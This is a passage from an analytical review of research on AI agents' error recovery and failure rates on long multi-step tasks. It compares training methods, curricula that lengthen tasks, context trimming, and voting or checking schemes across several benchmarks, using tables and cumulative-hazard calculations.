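### Can a small trained model beat a stronger one?

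Kimi-K3, one of the six agents, completed 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start, compared with 24.5% for the trained 35-billion-parameter model. But when Hu and colleagues returned Kimi-K3 to its own failed runs, it detected between 7.8% and 18.5% of its errors, depending on how many steps had passed.

From the same starting points, the trained model completed more tasks than Kimi-K3 only when the error was recent. Starting immediately after the error, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. Starting ten steps after the error, the figures were 10.1% and 7.4%. The two models were level at 15 steps, and Kimi-K3 was ahead at 20 steps, 23.1% to 15.2%. Kimi-K3 earned more partial credit at every distance from the error.

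This comparison favours the trained model because every starting point came from a run in which Kimi-K3 had failed. A model with different weaknesses could do better from those points without any training in repair. Hu and colleagues did not report testing the untrained version of the 35-billion-parameter model on them, which would have shown how much the training contributed. There were also only 175 starting points, or about 29 at each distance, so a gap of five percentage points amounts to one or two cases.

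General strength still seemed to matter for finishing a task after an error. GPT 5.5, which had the best clean-start result at 85%, completed between 19% and 26% of tasks from its own failures, more than any of the other five agents at every distance. None of the three original open agents exceeded 6.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. It completed 68.9% of tasks from a clean start and noticed up to 44% of its errors, but never completed more than 7.7% of the tasks after one. (GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that its results rest on 69 starting points.)

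*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison of training and size. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model to direct a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them in the right places. The model first imitated example runs, some of which included repairs. It then practised with Turn-GSPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each action separately.

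After every move, a program scores the scene, adding points for progress and subtracting them for errors such as a misplaced object. The reward depends mainly on how much the score changes, so correcting a misplaced object earns a reward even if the task later fails. The method also compares each action only with others of the same type. Rewarding whole runs instead left the model slightly worse at completing tasks without errors than it had been before reinforcement learning.

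Wang and colleagues tested the model and several larger ones from 1,503 starting points. A third were at the beginning of a task, a third were partway through, and a third came just after an error. Strict success means completing the task without errors such as grasping or misplacing the wrong object. The recovery rate is the share of existing errors that the model corrected:

| Model | Success | Strict success | Recovery rate |
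|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 8.1% | 2.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 26.6% | 10.3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 15.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.2% | 27.2% | 57.7% |
| 2-billion-parameter model after imitation | 19.0% | 10.6% | 42.5% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 20.9% | 65.5% |

The trained model started as the Qwen3-VL model in the first row. Training raised its recovery rate by 39 percentage points, while the Qwen3-VL model with over 100 times as many parameters was only 9 points better than the small model before training. The trained model corrected more errors than Qwen3.8-Max but completed fewer tasks.

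The trained model had an advantage because it had practised in the simulator used for the test, though on different tasks, while the larger models were new to it. Wang and colleagues also limited every model to 500 tokens of reasoning, which may have held back the strongest ones. About 70% of the overall gain in recovery during reinforcement learning came from the model learning to move the robot's arm when it blocked the camera, which raised its recovery rate in those cases from 41% to 89%. Its recovery rate for misplaced objects rose less, from 27% to 40%.

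The model still needed practice on errors. When Wang and colleagues left error situations out of the reinforcement learning, the recovery rate fell slightly, to 39.1%. As with the computer-use agent, practice on errors also seems to have helped the model in cases without errors. Excluding the error cases, the average strict success rate was about 11.7% before reinforcement learning, 15.5% after reinforcement learning without error situations, and 20.3% after reinforcement learning with them.

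### Is the benefit larger on long tasks?

If recovery training prevents late failures in particular, it should cut the cumulative hazard by a larger fraction on long tasks than on short ones. The robot study allows a rough check. Strict success reportedly rose by the following amounts during reinforcement learning, and the averages of the two columns match the overall rates:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
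|---|---|---|
| Strict success before | 11.72% | 9.57% |
| Strict success after | 23.30% | 18.48% |
| Cumulative hazard before | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| Cumulative hazard after | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| Reduction | 32% | 28% |

The training reduced early and late failures by about the same proportion, and the small difference is well within sampling error. It seems to have lowered the overall failure rate without making late failures rarer relative to early ones.

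The calculation is rough for three reasons. The short and long tasks may differ in difficulty as well as length. Two-thirds of the runs started partway through a task or after an error, so a long task didn't always leave the model much work to do. A model may also get no credit under strict success for misplacing an object and then putting it right, which is the ability being studied.

The test also had little chance of detecting a change in late failures. Before reinforcement learning, the cumulative hazard on long tasks was only 0.20 higher than on short ones, so most failures had little to do with the extra length. Afterwards, the difference was 0.23. If long tasks begin like short ones, the measured risk in the extra part did not fall, but sampling error could hide a sizeable change in a difference this small.

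ALFWorld offers another rough comparison. Some of its tasks require the agent to put one object in a given place, and others require it to do this with two. Here are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model in PivotOPD:

| Training | Success with one object | Success with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 32.5% |
| With prevention | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| With prevention and recovery | 87.6% | 58.5% |

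Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the full method cut the cumulative hazard by 56% on tasks with one object and 52% on the longer tasks with two, so the longer tasks did not benefit more. Adding recovery training to prevention did appear to help more on the longer tasks, cutting the cumulative hazard by 36%, compared with 25% on tasks with one object. But this difference is hard to interpret, because there were only 274 test tasks divided among six types, and results varied so much that recovery training lowered success from 71% to 56% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp.

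The clearest hint of a larger benefit comes from versions of BFCL-v3 tasks with a large amount of irrelevant data added. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ReflectPO cut the 8-billion-parameter model's cumulative hazard by 24% on these versions and by 10% on the standard ones. It cut the 4-billion-parameter model's hazard by 8% on the longer versions and not at all on the standard ones. The added data lengthens the context but doesn't require more work, so the result may reflect better handling of distracting information more than better repair.

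## Do training on longer tasks and better handling of context stop errors from building up?

Failures late in a task can also become rarer without agents getting better at fixing their mistakes. Developers can train agents on longer tasks, so that later steps become familiar, or limit how much old material an agent has to work through. Training on longer tasks can improve success even beyond the trained lengths, but the few results broken down by length don't show a benefit that keeps growing as tasks get longer. Changing what a model sees at each step requires no training and sometimes has a much larger effect.

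### Why one reward at the end is a weak signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent often gets a single reward at the end of a run, based on whether it completed the task. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell which of the many decisions in a run deserve credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 1.2% of runs. If it makes 16 attempts, there is an 83% chance that all of them fail and give it nothing to learn from. Late steps are the hardest to learn because few runs reach them without a mistake. About 41% of runs reach step 5 that way, but only 1.4% reach step 20. In nearly all the others, the task has already failed by then, so the last action earns the same reward whether it is good or bad.

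Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, worked out how the problem grows with length. In their simplified model, the ratio of signal to noise in a batch of N runs is proportional to

N × s,

where s is the probability of getting every step right. Since s shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer, the number of runs needed for a useful update grows exponentially.

They show two ways around this. If the agent masters short tasks before moving to slightly longer ones, it usually reaches the newest step without a mistake, and the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the task's length. Rewarding every correct step has a similar effect, because the signal about a step then depends on the chance of reaching that step rather than of finishing the whole task. But the agent still learns little about steps it rarely reaches.

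Rewarding single steps can also require many human labels. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites a well-known study in which rewarding each step of a mathematical solution worked better than rewarding the final answer, but took 800,000 human labels. Researchers have since tried to avoid the need for these labels. Some methods give credit to segments of a run, and others train a model to score steps, though such a model may reward steps that only look right. Rewards for reaching milestones have a similar weakness, since the agent still earns the reward if the milestone's check misses an error.

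### Chaining short problems into long ones

To test the idea of gradually lengthening tasks, Motwani and colleagues linked school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, first on single problems and then on chains of two, three, four and five. Only the final answer earned a reward. They then tested it on chains of up to eight problems and compared it with a copy that had trained for as long on single problems only:

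| Problems in the chain | Before training | After single problems only | After chains of one to five | Cut in cumulative hazard from training on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% | 49% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% | 37% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% | 38% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 30% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.3% | 3.5% | – |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0% | 3.2% | – |
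| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | – |

In the last three rows, accuracy on chains longer than those used in training rose only from almost nothing to a few percent. The improvement was clearer at an earlier stage, when training on chains of up to three raised the model's accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%.

Training on chains cut the cumulative hazard more on chains than on single problems, so it changed the shape of the curve, but the cut was largest for chains of two. Dividing each success rate by the one in the row above roughly estimates how often the model solves the next problem after getting the earlier ones right. This rate rose from 42% to 68% for the second problem, from 57% to 62% for the third, and from 33% to 52% for the fourth. For the fifth, it was 53% before training and 52% after. The estimates are uneven because the chains of each length contain different problems, but there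 is no sign that training helped more on later problems in a chain.

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems but 35% of linked pairs. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of the pairs. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Linking may also make the problems harder, because it replaces their original numbers with calculated ones.

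Two other copies of the model had the same amount of training on different selections of chain lengths. Training only on chains of five raised accuracy on pairs to 43% but lowered it on chains of five to 1.5%, as expected if the model rarely earned a reward. Training on a random mixture of lengths was worse than no training, with accuracy on pairs falling to 13%. The theory doesn't explain this, since the mixture contained plenty of short chains that the model could solve. That training run may have gone wrong, which would exaggerate the advantage of going from short chains to long ones. The theory also assumes that the model masters each length before moving on, but it was solving only 56% of pairs when it moved on to chains of three.

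### Allowing more turns as training goes on

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) gradually raised the number of turns the agent could take during training, rather than lengthening the tasks. In their web-search environment, an agent with a fixed limit of ten turns learned quickly at first, but its performance then collapsed. With a limit of five turns, training was stable but stopped improving early. Starting with a low limit and raising it avoided both problems.

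Their crafting game, TextCraft, provides results by depth, roughly the number of layers of intermediate items that the agent has to make. The reported percentages imply the following numbers of completed tasks:

| Model | Depth 1 (31 tasks) | Depth 2 (41 tasks) | Depth 3 (25 tasks) | Depth 4 (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 25 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 30 | 35 | 12 | 0 |
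| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 31 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rising turn limit | 31 | 40 | 19 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning helped a great deal, especially at depth 3. Raising the turn limit led to two more successes out of 100 tasks, one at depth 3 and one at depth 4. The depth 4 result is a single success in three tries, though Xi and colleagues describe it as a sign of unusual robustness on the hardest tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, raising the limit also added only two successes, from 11 to 13 out of 50.

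The two untrained models come from the same family. The larger model's cumulative hazard was about 85% lower than the smaller model's at depth 1 and 82% lower at depth 2. This is close to the even reduction that Hamilton attributes to size, although the depth 1 figure is based on only seven failures across both models.

Xi and colleagues argue that further training and more computation at run time have more potential than larger models. Their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% across five environments, compared with 43% for Qwen2.5-72B and 47% for Llama-3.1-70B. But only the small model had trained in those environments. On TextCraft, Llama completed 93 tasks without that training, two more than the best of the models that had it.

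Allowing more turns or longer answers doesn't always help. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. *R-Horizon* (2025) raised the maximum length of a model's answers from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 32,000. In the last stage, the answers got much longer, but accuracy hardly improved on either single problems or linked pairs.

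Long examples can hurt in imitation learning too. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained agents to imitate a stronger model's runs and varied how much of each run they used. Agents trained on the first 12,000 tokens scored 29 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, while those trained on the first 16,000 scored 26. Agents that had seen only short openings tended to stop too early, and those that had seen long runs tended to continue for too long. The researchers attribute this to runs differing more from each other the longer they go on, which leaves fewer comparable examples of each late situation. Late steps are therefore hard to learn by imitation as well as from rewards.

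### Practising the last steps first

An agent can get more practice at late steps if it starts near the end. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) replayed the opening of a successful run and let the model finish the task. They moved the starting point earlier when most of the model's attempts succeeded, and later when nearly all of them failed. In tests, the model always had to do the whole task.

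On the standard BFCL tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 52% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 59% after training that began near the end of each task. Training that began at the start of each task, with the same rule for moving the starting point, gave 55%, so where training begins seems to matter. The best version favoured starting points from which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. It reached 60.7%, and also did better than ordinary training with models of 1.7 billion parameters (30% against 22%) and 4 billion (60% against 54%). By the end of training, all 16 attempts failed in 12% of groups, compared with 23% under the ordinary method. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

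In this method, the model always takes over from a run that has gone well. It learns what to do late in a task when everything so far is correct, but gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes, which is when self-conditioning leads to more errors. *Depth Before Breadth* addresses this by first moving the starting point backwards along successful runs and then adding starting points that the model reached by itself.

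Better practice at later steps should help most on long tasks, but *SERO* (2026) didn't find this pattern. The method learns from continuations that an oracle provides and the agent's environment can execute. The researchers added it to GraphGPO, another reinforcement-learning method, and grouped the ALFWorld household tasks by the length of an expert's plan:

| Length of plan | Familiar rooms, without and with SERO | New rooms, without and with SERO |
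|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 steps | 90.4% → 98.7% | 89.0% → 95.2% |
| 6 steps | 91.7% → 98.4% | 91.9% → 91.6% |
| 7 steps or more | 90.0% → 90.1% | 83.5% → 87.3% |

SERO cut the cumulative hazard of the shortest plans by 87% in familiar rooms and 58% in new ones. For the longest plans, the cuts were 1% and 25%. The method therefore helped most on short tasks, whereas a remedy for late failures should help most on long ones. However, the results for long plans varied a lot between runs, and plans of five and seven steps don't differ much in length.

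Most studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, report only an average over all their tasks, which can't show whether the success curve has changed shape. If the average rises from 50% to 60%, success may have gone from 80% to 100% on short tasks and stayed at 20% on long ones, or stayed at 80% on short tasks and risen from 20% to 40% on long ones.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent in stages, with a longer time limit at each stage. It beat Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, by 11% on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research. The smaller model had also learned from a frontier model's runs, so the result doesn't show how much the longer time limits contributed. It also doesn't show whether they reduced failures late in a task in particular.

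### When a trained model meets a longer task

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer to longer tasks more directly. In each task, a model performs 4, 8 or 16 steps, such as sorting or filtering, on tables. At each step the model sees all the tables made so far and picks one of two suggested operations. A program rejects any invalid choice without damaging the work, and the model may make twice as many calls as the task has steps.

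| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Trained on 4-step tasks | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Separate copies, each trained on the tested length | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The copy trained on four-step tasks had almost no success on longer ones. If the risk per step were constant, 50% success at four steps would mean about 25% at eight, so the risk must have been higher in the longer tasks. Training on the longer tasks removed most of this extra risk, which is the best evidence here that such training can reduce late failures. But each length had its own trained copy, so the last row doesn't show one model staying reliable at every length.

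The program in this experiment rejected errors, so they couldn't build up, but the number of tables did. When the researchers showed the model only the table needed for the correct next operation, the same copy trained on four-step tasks completed 20 of 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. Before this change, even from an error-free intermediate state, it picked the right operation only about half the time in the later part of the sixteen-step tasks, no better than guessing between two options. When shown only the needed table, it was right 98% of the time.

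A longer prompt alone doesn't explain the failures. Adding eight irrelevant tables to the eight-step tasks more than quadrupled the prompt's length, but correct choices fell only from 138 to 136 out of 160. The shorter view also contains a hint, because the evaluator must know the right operation to choose which table to keep. When the researchers gave the model the same hint in words, it completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with all the tables visible and 19 of 20 with the shorter view. With a simple rule that kept the two newest tables without using the answer, the model completed none of those 20 tasks.

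Training on longer tasks had mixed results in a second experiment, which tested Qwen3.8-27B on simulated science tasks. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 runs on short tasks but 5 of 30 on tasks of 41 to 100 actions. When trained on tasks of mixed lengths, the model made individual choices that matched the reference solution more often (82% against 70%), but it completed fewer runs overall (27 of 90, against 46 of 90). The training sets differed in more than length, so the longer tasks may not have caused the drop in completed runs.

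### Removing history and what it costs

Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning without further training. Asking a model to verify its own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Any method that trains a model to manage its context should therefore have to work better than simply removing old turns.

Chen and colleagues describe several methods for managing an agent's context. Context-Folding removes the details of a subtask from the context once the agent finishes it. ACON adapts its compression to what later steps will need, because general-purpose summaries lose details that turn out to matter. MemPO uses reinforcement learning to train the model to decide what to keep. *LexiHorizon* (2026) keeps all of a search agent's reasoning and actions, but only the most recent tool results in full.

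Models can also learn from training examples to select context better. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a model trained on 7,000 coding tasks and 1,000 pairs of contrasting contexts did better on five long-task benchmarks than one trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks. These results are again averages, so the gain may be just as large on the shorter tasks.

Removing history may lead a model to make fewer new mistakes, but it also prevents the model from correcting mistakes made in the removed turns. The running-sum experiment obscures this drawback because the model needs only the latest total to continue. If that total is wrong, the model can find the error only by going back over earlier turns. The computer-use agents that saw only their 20 latest screenshots had the same difficulty with errors from 25 steps earlier.

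In the three-state model, lowering the chance of repair from 30% to 10% per step doubled the long-run hazard. If shorter histories reduced repair by that much but also halved the error rate, the hazard would stay at about 0.5%. An agent could keep some of its ability to repair errors by saving the full record in a file and checking it when something looks wrong, but it would first have to notice the problem.

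Summaries may also drop instructions. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that compression can silently erase safety rules given to an agent at the start of a run, since a rule seems irrelevant until a situation arises where the agent might break it. A full context isn't always the cause of late failures, however. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered, but the breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context filled up.

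### Checks and votes outside the model

The software around a model can also lower the hazard by having the model attempt each step several times and taking the majority answer. If the model makes independent errors on 5% of steps, a vote among three attempts lowers the error rate to 0.7%, and the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right rises from 8% to about 70%. Voting helps much less when the model repeats its errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time on 4% of steps, and its other errors are random, voting leaves an error rate of about 4% and raises the chance of success to only 13%.

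Voting, like the averaging Hägele and colleagues tried, removes only random errors. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on the running sum. Voting also can't remove a mistake already in the context, because every vote is based on the same history.

Splitting a task into pieces and checking each one can catch errors that have already happened. If an agent has a 1% chance of error per step and never repairs its errors, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If a program checks its work after every ten steps, catches 80% of faulty pieces and makes the agent redo them until they pass, success rises to about 81%. Even these imperfect checks cut the risk of failure per piece from nearly 10% to about 2%, though the risk still doesn't fall from one piece to the next. Giving each piece its own context, as some of the systems in Chen and colleagues' survey do, also stops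 an error in one subtask from influencing unrelated ones.

The check has to bring in information the model doesn't already have. According to Chen and colleagues, models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside feedback. In one comparison they cite, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its own errors, while the most accurate of the three models compared corrected 17%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, increasing a model's size would not make its self-checking more dependable.

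None of these gains should count as an effect of training, because the model's weights stay the same. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without further training went from completing none of 20 sixteen-step tasks to completing 16, only because its context contained fewer tables. If a developer had trained the model and shortened its context at the same time, they could have credited the training with all 16 successes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much of agents' ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

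Researchers can separate the effects of training and the new software by testing trained and untrained models with and without the software. Nie and colleagues' comparisons suggest that these effects may not simply add together. Copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on sixteen-step tasks with the shorter view completed all 50 test tasks with that view, but none when they were shown every table.
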